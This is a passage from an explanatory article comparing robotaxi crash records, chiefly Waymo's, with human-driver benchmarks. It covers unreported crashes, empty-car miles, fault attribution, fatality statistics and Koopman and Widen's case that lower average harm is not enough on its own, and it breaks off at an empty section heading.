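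Impaired drivers are harder to separate out. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but the mileage data do not show how many miles drunk people drove. Koopman and Widen treat leaving impaired drivers out as a policy choice. One reason to keep them in is that comparing driverless cars with the general average shows how the cars would change the number of crashes in traffic as it is now. A benchmark of sober drivers instead measures how well the computer drives.

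### Human crashes that nobody reports

Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report to NHTSA any contact that caused damage or injury, however slight. Since then, they have had to report a crash that causes only property damage if the damage exceeds $1,000. Human drivers often swap details and leave without calling the police. NHTSA's researchers estimate that police never hear of about 60 per cent of damage-only crashes and 32 per cent of crashes with non-fatal injuries. An uncorrected comparison therefore makes human drivers look better than they are, but nobody knows exactly how large the correction should be.

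Scanlon and colleagues tried two corrections for unreported crashes. Using NHTSA's estimates, they calculated that human drivers have 8.9 crashes of any kind per million miles. A study that recorded drivers with cameras and sensors estimated that 84 per cent of damage-only crashes go unreported, and using that figure raises the rate to 19.8. A fleet with 12 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 34 per cent higher than the first figure and 39 per cent lower than the second. The result also depends on which driverless crashes are counted. In one Waymo study described in the RAVE checklist, 48 per cent of the company's crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

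Researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing only more serious crashes, such as those that set off an airbag. But some severe injuries also go unreported. San Francisco health officials who checked hospital records found no police report for 39 per cent of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28 per cent of severely injured pedestrians. Tow-aways are a poor basis for comparison because a driverless car may need a tow after a light collision that damages a sensor, whereas a person could have driven the same car home.

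The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, instead judged which driverless crashes were serious enough that police would normally have received a report. According to Carrier Management (2026), the IIHS researchers counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept only 22 per cent of 736 crashes.

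Such judgements could favour the companies, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 driverless Waymo crashes that qualified for the comparison in about 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 200. The researchers would have had to wrongly exclude more than 130 other Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

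### Pandemic years

Koopman also distrusts benchmarks from the pandemic, when driving habits changed. Starting in 2020, crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles moved in opposite directions, so no single national correction would fit both.

The years 2021 and 2022 were more alike. The rate of injury crashes fell by about 6 per cent nationally and in Los Angeles, and rose by 5 per cent in San Francisco. An error of that size could matter if a company claims a 10 per cent improvement, but not if it claims 80 per cent.

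The death rate has changed more, falling from 1.37 per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025. A fleet that matched the 2025 rate would therefore look 20 per cent safer than human drivers if it were compared with the 2021 rate.

The simplest remedy is to compare data from the same years, as IIHS did. But police data can take years to appear, while companies report driverless crashes monthly, so an up-to-date comparison has to use older figures for human drivers.

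### Miles with nobody in the car

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but a robotaxi is often empty. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Koopman objects that these empty miles lower the number of injury crashes even if the driving is no better.

Suppose each person in a two-car collision has a 20 per cent chance of injury. If each car holds one person, 36 per cent of collisions injure somebody. If one car is empty, 20 per cent do. A fleet that drives half its miles empty and the rest with one passenger would therefore have 22 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even if it had the same collisions. The reduction is larger when a car hits a tree, because an empty car has no occupant to injure, and much smaller when it hits a pedestrian.

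*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lists this "occupancy confound" among three pitfalls in comparing driverless and human crash data. Airbag deployments are less sensitive to it because they depend mainly on how hard the cars collide. Scanlon and colleagues' checklist also suggests estimating the chance of injury from the change in speed during the collision. This estimate doesn't depend on who was in the car, but it requires assumptions about seats and seat belts and tends to exaggerate the danger of gentle collisions.

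Empty miles also add traffic. If the hypothetical fleet drives half its miles empty, its 2.5 crashes per million miles become 5.0 per million miles with a passenger. Private cars with the average rate of 4.0 could carry those passengers the same distance with fewer crashes. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares, so they may be the fairer comparison.

### Choosing what to publish and what to compare

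NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. As long as publishing mileage is voluntary, a company with a poor record has little reason to do it. IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its miles, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), and Waymo supports stronger reporting rules.

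A company can also choose a favourable benchmark. Cruise compared its driverless fleet with human ride-hail drivers, using a University of Michigan study of 5.6 million miles of their driving. The study found 64.9 crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues' two estimates for crashes of any kind in the city were 10.5 and 17.6. A fleet with 20 crashes per million miles would be 69 per cent below the Michigan figure but 14 per cent above Scanlon and colleagues' higher estimate. Ride-hail drivers may face harder conditions than other drivers, but the Michigan study may also have counted lighter contacts. Scanlon and colleagues could not tell how severe a contact had to be for the study to count it as a crash.

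The RAVE checklist makes such choices easier to detect. Researchers who follow it explain which outcomes they left out, show how much their results depend on their methods, and underestimate the driverless cars' safety when in doubt. Its 15 authors include university researchers, insurers, and employees of Waymo and Cruise, whose own cars are judged in such studies.

### Crashes blamed on someone else

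In slides from a talk, Koopman (2024) noted that Waymo and Cruise both emphasised "at fault" crashes when each reported on its first million driverless miles. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect, so human drivers keep running into it. A company running such cars could report no at-fault crashes even if they crashed twice as often as human-driven ones. He also objects to companies assigning the blame themselves, using data they do not release.

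Waymo now counts crashes "regardless of who was at fault". Human benchmarks that count crashed vehicles do the same, because they include both cars in a collision. Koopman has acknowledged that Waymo's studies "have gotten a bit better". The insurance comparison is not conclusive, however, because liability claims leave out crashes that nobody holds the insured party responsible for.

Even a count of every crashed vehicle misses vehicles that contribute to a crash without being hit. Suppose a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it. The company may have to report this to NHTSA if the robotaxi contributed or someone alleges that it did. Most police databases do not list the undamaged car, so Scanlon and colleagues could not include such cases in their benchmark. A fair comparison must also leave them out of the driverless count, although the robotaxi may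 have caused the crash.

### A driver who never looks away

In collision avoidance tests, Waymo's software has to match a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This is a demanding test of reactions, since no real driver is always looking in the right place. But it can't be used to predict how many crashes robotaxis would prevent, because the drivers they replace are not ideal.

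Koopman criticises models that leave out earlier caution, and his criticism applies to NIEON because it responds only once the conflict is visible. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van near a school, 12 metres ahead of the car, and every driver in the table below brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The speeds and response times are invented.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Time to respond | Result |
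|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 25 mph | 0.4 seconds | Hits the child at 10 mph |
| Ideal driver who responds only to the visible conflict | 25 mph | 0.9 seconds | Hits the child at 22 mph |
| Careful driver who has slowed near the school | 15 mph | 1.2 seconds | Stops 0.7 metres short |

The driverless car beats the ideal driver and passes the test. The careful driver reacts the slowest of the three but is the only one not to hit the child.

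Crash rates can reveal a lack of caution that the simulation misses, because a car that drives too fast past schools will eventually hit more children. But those crashes are rare, so gathering enough evidence could take years. Waymo's other release criteria, such as obedience to traffic rules, address part of the problem, but they may not catch this kind of driving, since 25 mph can be legal and still too fast beside a row of parked vans.

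Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. For defensive driving, Koopman similarly proposes that the car should avoid crashes about as well as a competent commercial driver. He would ask whether it did everything reasonable to prevent the crash, including slowing down in advance. Neither this standard nor NIEON is always stricter. The NIEON driver never glances away at the wrong moment, as a careful driver checking a mirror might, but doesn't have to anticipate hazards such as the child, as a careful driver would.

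NIEON has a practical advantage because engineers can run it thousands of times in simulation. A careful driver's judgement is harder to turn into equations, and official mileage data do not separate careful drivers from careless ones. Researchers can measure professional drivers, but the data they compare must use the same measures. An opinion piece in City Journal discusses a report that compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers, who had 16 crashes causing death or serious injury in 1.75 billion miles in 2025. That is about 0.009 per million miles, a twelfth of the 2022 national rate of 0.11 for passenger vehicles on surface streets. New York's drivers may be unusually careful, but a gap that large suggests the two sources count serious injuries differently.

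## What do robotaxi crash records show so far?

Waymo has driven much farther without a human driver than any other American company, and it is the only one that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. In its latest analysis, Waymo compared 271.3 million driverless miles, driven through June 2026, with human driving on surface streets in the same five areas. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault.

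| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals include chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not uncertainty in the human crash rate.

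The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, though it looks the most impressive. The result for all injuries is based on far more crashes, so the choice of benchmark affects it more than chance does. Waymo adjusted the human injury rate upward to account for crashes not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

The results also differ by city.

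| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% (62–78%) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% (87–93%) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% (55–74%) |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% (71–92%) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% (74–95%) |

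Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are similar, but the reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco because human drivers there have over three times as many injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix. The overall reduction of 82 per cent therefore depends partly on where Waymo drove.

The reduction also depends on the kind of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had 88, a reduction of only 48 per cent. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

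Crash reports support this explanation. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Robotaxis also have some risks of their own. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* covers an earlier set of 45 crashes, three of which happened because a passenger opened a door into someone's path.

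### The Insurance Institute's study

Researchers outside Waymo reached a similar result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. They excluded freeways and counted only robotaxi crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. At least two of the three had to agree on each case; otherwise, all three discussed it.

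Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent interval, 60 to 75 per cent).

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
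| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because it is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from 87 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports a large reduction in injury crashes.

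In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of 35 per cent, while Waymo reports 90. The two measured different outcomes and compared Waymo's cars with different human drivers. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, while Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's researchers had earlier estimated the human rate for police-reported crashes in San Francisco County at 5.86 per million miles. Against that figure, the same 25 crashes would give a reduction of 73 per cent. The IIHS comparison therefore probably understates Waymo's reduction in San Francisco, but chance alone is unlikely to explain even the reduction it found.

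Pooling the cities had little effect on the overall result. Los Angeles accounted for 41 per cent of the human miles but only 10 per cent of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there changes the overall reduction from 68 per cent to 67.

Teoh and colleagues could not adjust their comparison for speed limits because the human mileage data do not record them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets, where a crash is less likely to be serious.

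In the crash records studied, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. Koopman imagined a robotaxi that brakes so hard that people keep hitting it. Such a car should be rear-ended more often than a human-driven one, and these records show no sign of that.

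Other categories had too few crashes for a clear result. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent above the human rate, but that was based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 3.7 times as high. In Waymo's later analysis, its vehicles had nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

IIHS is funded by insurers, so it has no stake in Waymo's success, but it relied on the company for both the mileage and the descriptions of the crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* shows why such descriptions should be read carefully. The paper used a language model to read crash reports from all the companies and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model agreed in only seven, apparently because it followed the companies' wording.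 A human reader could make the same mistake. However, when the paper used the recorded damage instead, the automated vehicle was still rarely the one that hit the other from behind.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". He added that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a much larger fleet continuously.

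### Insurance claims

Liability claims provide another check, because they come from people who say a Waymo car harmed them or their property. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two comparisons. Chen and Shladover (2024) summarise the earlier one in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. Waymo's driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property-damage claims per million miles for human drivers in the same postal areas. That study covered only 3.8 million miles.

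The later comparison covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It found that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo's counts were nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had roughly 75 and 25 over the same distance. Allowing for chance in Waymo's counts, the reduction was between 77 and 95 per cent for property damage and between 71 and 99 per cent for injuries.

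These studies do not depend on police reports or on anyone's judgement of which crashes were minor, so it is reassuring that their results match those of the other studies. But they are not fully independent, because Waymo took part in them.

### What independent researchers add

Without mileage, researchers cannot say how often other companies' cars crash, but they can compare the kinds of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares 828 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was between a fifth and a half as large among driverless crashes as among human ones. Crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path also made up a much smaller share. The finding about turns is less certain, because nobody could check the model's labels for that category against the recorded data.

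The paper also measures how much empty cars distort injury figures. Among driverless crashes that caused a clear injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, 28 per cent hurt someone, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human drivers.

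That correction would not eliminate Waymo's advantage. If all its cars had carried passengers, and injuries had increased in the same proportion, its rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.05 injury crashes per million miles, still 72 per cent below the human benchmark. The estimate is rough because cars with passengers may drive on different roads and at different times from empty ones.

Some academic results are less favourable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* recounts that in 2024 Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and nearly twice as likely when turning. The data combined driverless technology with driver assistance, which a person has to supervise, so these figures do not describe Waymo's robotaxis. They suggest,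 though, that a system with a good average can still do badly in some conditions.

### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese companies

Cruise's record shows why Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies. Both ran driverless cars in San Francisco and sent their crash reports to the same agency, but Teoh and colleagues judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's. They thought the robotaxi was or may have been the main contributor in 22 per cent of Cruise's serious driverless crashes and 16 per cent of Waymo's.

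These percentages do not show that Cruise crashed more often per mile, and some of the difference is due to where and when each company drove. But the companies also used different software and made different decisions about what a car should do after a collision. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 because Cruise had designed it to pull over after a collision, and no one could have predicted that from Waymo's record.

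Zoox reported 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of them serious enough to count. None of its reports listed the car as driverless, so they describe vehicles with a supervisor on board and cannot show how safe Zoox's service is without one.

The IIHS data end in December 2024, before Tesla began its robotaxi service. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles with Full Self-Driving than Waymo's fleet has covered, but a person supervises the system and corrects its mistakes. A low crash rate under supervision would not show how the software would perform alone.

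NHTSA's reporting order applies only to crashes in the United States, so it provides no data on the robotaxis that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate in Chinese cities. To compare those services with human drivers, a researcher would need their crashes and mileage, along with Chinese police data that count crashes the same way.

The little evidence that covers several American companies is encouraging on one point. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that driverless cars were hit from behind far more often than they rear-ended other vehicles, even with Waymo excluded. However, most of the non-Waymo cars belonged to Cruise.

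### How many people have died?

News reports and crash filings describe three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, and there may be others.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. A 27-year-old man died.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A Waymo slowed to turn right and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit it from behind and the rider fell into the road, according to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another car then hit the motorcycle, and the rider died.
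- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man, which caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The 271 million miles in Waymo's latest data include two known fatal crashes, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened later. IIHS found no fatal crashes through the end of 2024.

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths over that distance. Two deaths is fewer, but the difference could easily be luck. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have two deaths or fewer 37 per cent of the time, according to the Poisson formula.

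For a count of two, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 events, or from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. That range extends from 93 per cent below the human average to about 2.2 times that average, so the record does not show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human drivers.

As with other crashes, it is fairer to count the vehicles involved on both sides. This makes the record look better.

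| Human benchmark | Expected in 271 million miles | Chance of two or fewer if Waymo were no safer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles | 3.3 | 37% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes in the IIHS areas, 2021–2024 | 6.0 | 6% |
| Passenger vehicles in fatal crashes, county rates for 2022 | 7.6 | 2% |

The last row uses the rates that Waymo's researchers published for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the national rate for Austin and Atlanta. Its 2 per cent figure is below the usual 5 per cent threshold, so it would be evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human-driven ones. But that conclusion is not secure, because the row applies San Francisco's high rate to the whole Bay Area, and one more fatal crash that the reports above missed would raise the figure to almost 6 per cent.

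Koopman judged in May 2026 that no company yet had enough data on deaths. Waymo agrees about its own record and says this is why it does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes.

Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Chen and Shladover describe how the company reconstructed 72 of these crashes and replaced a human driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. That is good evidence that robotaxis can prevent familiar kinds of fatal crash, such as those caused by speeding. But the reconstructions include only fatal crashes that human drivers had, so they could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

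### Does the record predict what will happen next?

Waymo's results have been stable as its service has grown. It reported 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 7.1 million miles, and 82 per cent fewer at 170.7 million miles in December 2025. Waymo (2026) again gave 82 per cent in March, at more than 220 million miles, and the figure has not changed since.

There was no large decline in safety in the first half of 2026, assuming the human benchmark per mile changed little. Each total includes all the earlier miles, so the average could hide a recent decline. But the total stayed at 82 per cent while the fleet added another 100 million miles, so those new miles must also have had about 81 to 83 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

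The figures also imply that Waymo counted no new crashes with serious injuries in those 100 million miles, where its benchmark would predict about 20. Delay may explain part of this difference, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report. Even so, the recent record looks at least as good as the older one.

Waymo changed its software repeatedly during this period without a visible rise in the injury rate. This is evidence against Koopman's worry that each software update may invalidate earlier experience, at least for ordinary injuries. But the same period includes the August 2025 release that made some cars drive past stopped school buses. That fault spread through the fleet without raising the injury rate because it caused no injuries. A stable injury rate shows that Waymo's release process has avoided large increases in common kinds of harm, but it cannot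 rule out a rare and dangerous fault in the next release.

Outsiders cannot test individual software releases because Waymo publishes its miles by city but not by version. It pools versions because smaller samples would give less certain results. If Waymo rebuilt its cars around end-to-end learning, which Koopman says would make them a completely different vehicle, outsiders might not see a change in the public figures for months.

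#### New cities

Atlanta is the best recent test of whether Waymo's performance carries over to another city. In its first 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had about seven injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 56. In Austin, an early sample of half a million miles was too small to be informative, but later data show a clear reduction in crashes. But neither city gets much snow, and analysts cautioned in Quartz (2026) that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

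An insurer has to set a price before robotaxis have driven a mile in a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* therefore uses 648 Waymo crashes, many of them minor, from four cities to predict crash rates elsewhere. Its 95 per cent interval is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami, a range so wide that an insurer could hardly set a price.

The forecasts call for caution because the central estimate for Denver is about one crash per million miles, while none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. They also appear to leave out the effect of the software version, even though the model estimates a much higher crash rate for the version that most of the cars were using.

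The differences between the four cities are also less certain than they seem. The paper assumes that each city's share of Waymo's recent miles matches its share of all miles up to the end of 2025. That gives Phoenix 40 per cent, but Phoenix had only about a quarter of the four cities' miles in the next six months, so the method makes Phoenix look safer than it was and Austin look more dangerous.

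One city's crash rate does not predict another's well, even after a correction. On the paper's figures, the combined rate for the other three cities would predict about 345 crashes in Phoenix, which had 134. Using the 2026 shares of mileage lowers the prediction to about 177, which is still too high. Given the evidence from Atlanta, a large reduction in injuries is likely in a similar city, but an exact percentage for Denver in January would be a guess.

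#### Freeways

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because, the company says, its freeway mileage is still limited. IIHS also excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the study period. So neither result predicts how safe the cars would be if they returned to the freeways they left in November.

Crashes are more serious at higher speeds. In the IIHS sample, which included supervised vehicles, 18 per cent of crashes on roads with limits of 25 mph or less were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 44 per cent of only 16 crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph. A car that rarely hits others on city streets could hit them just as rarely on a freeway and still cause more severe injuries per crash.

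#### A much larger fleet

Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars would cover about 27 million miles a week if each drove as much as today's cars do. A larger fleet need not have a higher injury rate per mile, and the rate did not rise as the fleet grew in 2026. With more cars on the road, however, a faulty software release could hurt more people before Waymo withdrew it.

Suppose an update made the cars only as safe as human drivers, raising their injury crashes from 0.67 to 3.77 per million miles, and Waymo took three days to notice and withdraw it. Today's fleet would have about 8 more injury crashes than usual, and a fleet of 20,000 would have about 36. The problem would become apparent sooner in the larger fleet because the extra crashes would accumulate faster. But the larger fleet would be safer overall only if Waymo used that earlier warning to stop the cars sooner, or tried each update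 on a few cars before sending it to the rest.

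## Is being safer on average enough?

Suppose a few more years of data show that Waymo's cars kill far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The cars would then have a positive risk balance, meaning that they do less harm overall than comparable human drivers. Koopman would still want to know whom they kill and how.

The criterion of a positive risk balance comes from an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, which concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated vehicles only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, write that German carmakers in particular have followed it since. They call a positive risk balance "necessary but insufficient". Total harm can fall while one group of people becomes less safe, or while the car keeps making a mistake its developer could have corrected.

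### Ten thousand children

In his May 2026 essay on what counts as safe enough, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in marked school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He stresses that he does not expect this to happen. He guesses that the public would pay far more attention to the 10,000 children than to the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks it would be right to. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages in 2022, so children near schools would be in much more danger than they are now.

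Anyone who finds this outcome unacceptable must agree that more than the total number of deaths matters. But the example doesn't show which of its features makes the outcome unacceptable. The victims all belong to one group, that group is worse off than before, the cars are breaking the law, and the fault is obvious. If the same 10,000 deaths were spread across the population in the usual proportions, almost everyone would be safer than before and the objection would be much weaker.

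The obvious fault also makes the choice look easier than it might be. Once people knew that the cars ran red lights near schools, they would demand a repair, and the repair would save nearly all the children as well. But if the repair took a year, returning to human drivers in the meantime would protect the children and raise total deaths from 10,000 to 40,000. Koopman's example does not settle what to do in that case. It is also mainly a prediction about what the public would accept, and the public could be wrong.

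### One number or several limits

In their paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen describe a less extreme case, in which total deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. The table below shows this case as design A, with approximate numbers, and compares it with an invented alternative, design B.

| Deaths per year | Today | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,500 | 15,000 | 7,000 |
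| Everyone else | 32,500 | 5,000 | 17,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |

An engineer who minimises total deaths chooses A. If pedestrian deaths also must not rise, the engineer must choose B, even though 4,000 more people die each year than with A.

Koopman prefers the second approach, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The engineer sets a threshold for each requirement and accepts a design that meets every threshold. Doing very well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another, just as extra air doesn't help someone trapped without water.

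A designer could protect pedestrians and still optimise a single number by giving pedestrian deaths more weight. Design B scores better if each pedestrian death counts more than one and a half times as much as any other. Koopman rejects this approach because nobody can agree on the weights, and because any weighting lets one group's safety be traded for another's. He asks how many fire engines the same logic would let a robotaxi block if its passenger could afford the fines.

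But setting a threshold also involves a judgement about what one group's safety is worth. With a strict limit of 7,500 pedestrian deaths, a design that killed 7,501 pedestrians and nobody else would fail, while design B would pass with 24,000 deaths in total. Koopman softens the limit by forbidding only a "substantive" increase in risk, so someone still has to decide how much is substantive.

### Eight constraints

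Koopman's essay lists eight constraints that any practical definition of acceptable safety should address. He offers them as examples and accepts that others might set the thresholds differently.

| Constraint | What researchers could measure | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Crashes, injuries and deaths per mile, against a matched human benchmark | Which human drivers to use, and whether "no worse" is enough |
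| Defensive driving | How often the car fails to avoid a crash that a competent commercial driver would have avoided | How to model that driver |
| No risk transfer | Harm to each group of road users, compared with the harm human drivers cause them | Which groups to count, and how large an increase is "substantive" |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls | There is no numerical limit, and regulators judge case by case |
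| Road rules | Violations per opportunity, such as per stopped school bus | What rate is tolerable, and which violations are justified |
| Non-negligence | Behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence | How to apply licence rules to thousands of cars with the same driver |
| Conformance to standards | Independent audits against standards such as ISO 26262 and UL 4600 | Whether to make conformance compulsory in the United States |
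| Net transport risk | Deaths per head of population across all forms of transport | How much of any change to attribute to one company |

Even the first constraint is disputed. Koopman asks only that the cars be no worse than comparable human drivers. He and Widen cite a survey-based study that found people might tolerate a self-driving car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe.

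Koopman and Widen illustrate defensive driving with a case based on a 2022 robotaxi crash. A robotaxi turned left at night in front of a speeding car, predicting that the car would turn because it was in a turn-only lane. When the car went straight instead, the robotaxi stopped in its path. A careful driver would have waited a few seconds for the car to pass, even though the company could blame the speeding driver. Reviewers could ask whether a careful driver would have avoided each crash or near miss, although they would often disagree about the answer.

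#### Finding out who is worse off

Risk transfer is easy to measure for large groups. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, cites Waymo's figures over 220 million miles, which show 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injuries and 84 per cent fewer cyclist crashes than human drivers would have had. Those figures show no sign that passengers are becoming safer while pedestrians face more risk, as Koopman and Widen feared.

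Small groups are much harder to study. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the 271 million miles in Waymo's latest data. If one in 200 of those involved a wheelchair user, the expected number would be about five. A fleet that doubled the danger to wheelchair users would have about ten such crashes, and the increase would be statistically significant only slightly more than half the time. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, since an analyst who checks 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about one to look worse off by chance.

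Incidents can also be concentrated in one area for reasons other than risk transfer. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen consider this a concern, but note that the district is also one of the city's busiest for emergency calls. To show risk transfer, a researcher would need to compare the number of incidents there with the number of emergency calls.

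A developer can also transfer risk deliberately. Koopman and Widen suggest a simple rule for unavoidable crashes. The car may try to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They accept that this rule probably would not minimise deaths, but defend it as one that engineers can implement while people still disagree about what the best outcome would be.

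#### Lawbreaking and negligence

Deciding which traffic violations are justified is harder than counting them. A car may have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. Koopman and Widen would not excuse a car that rolled through stop signs, even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall. They think a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

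Their reason is that courts judge drivers on what they did in the particular case. They write that someone who has saved 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the manufacturer to be responsible when its computer drives in a way that would be negligent in a person.

The comparison with a human licence is harder to make for a fleet. Waymo knew of 12 citations its cars had received for passing stopped school buses during seven weeks of autumn 2025. A person with that record would probably lose their licence, but across the 3,067 cars that Waymo then recalled, the rate was about one citation per 256 cars. Koopman acknowledges that he has no simple way to count licence points for thousands of cars with the same driver, but he does not think regulators can therefore ignore the record.

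#### Safer miles, but more of them

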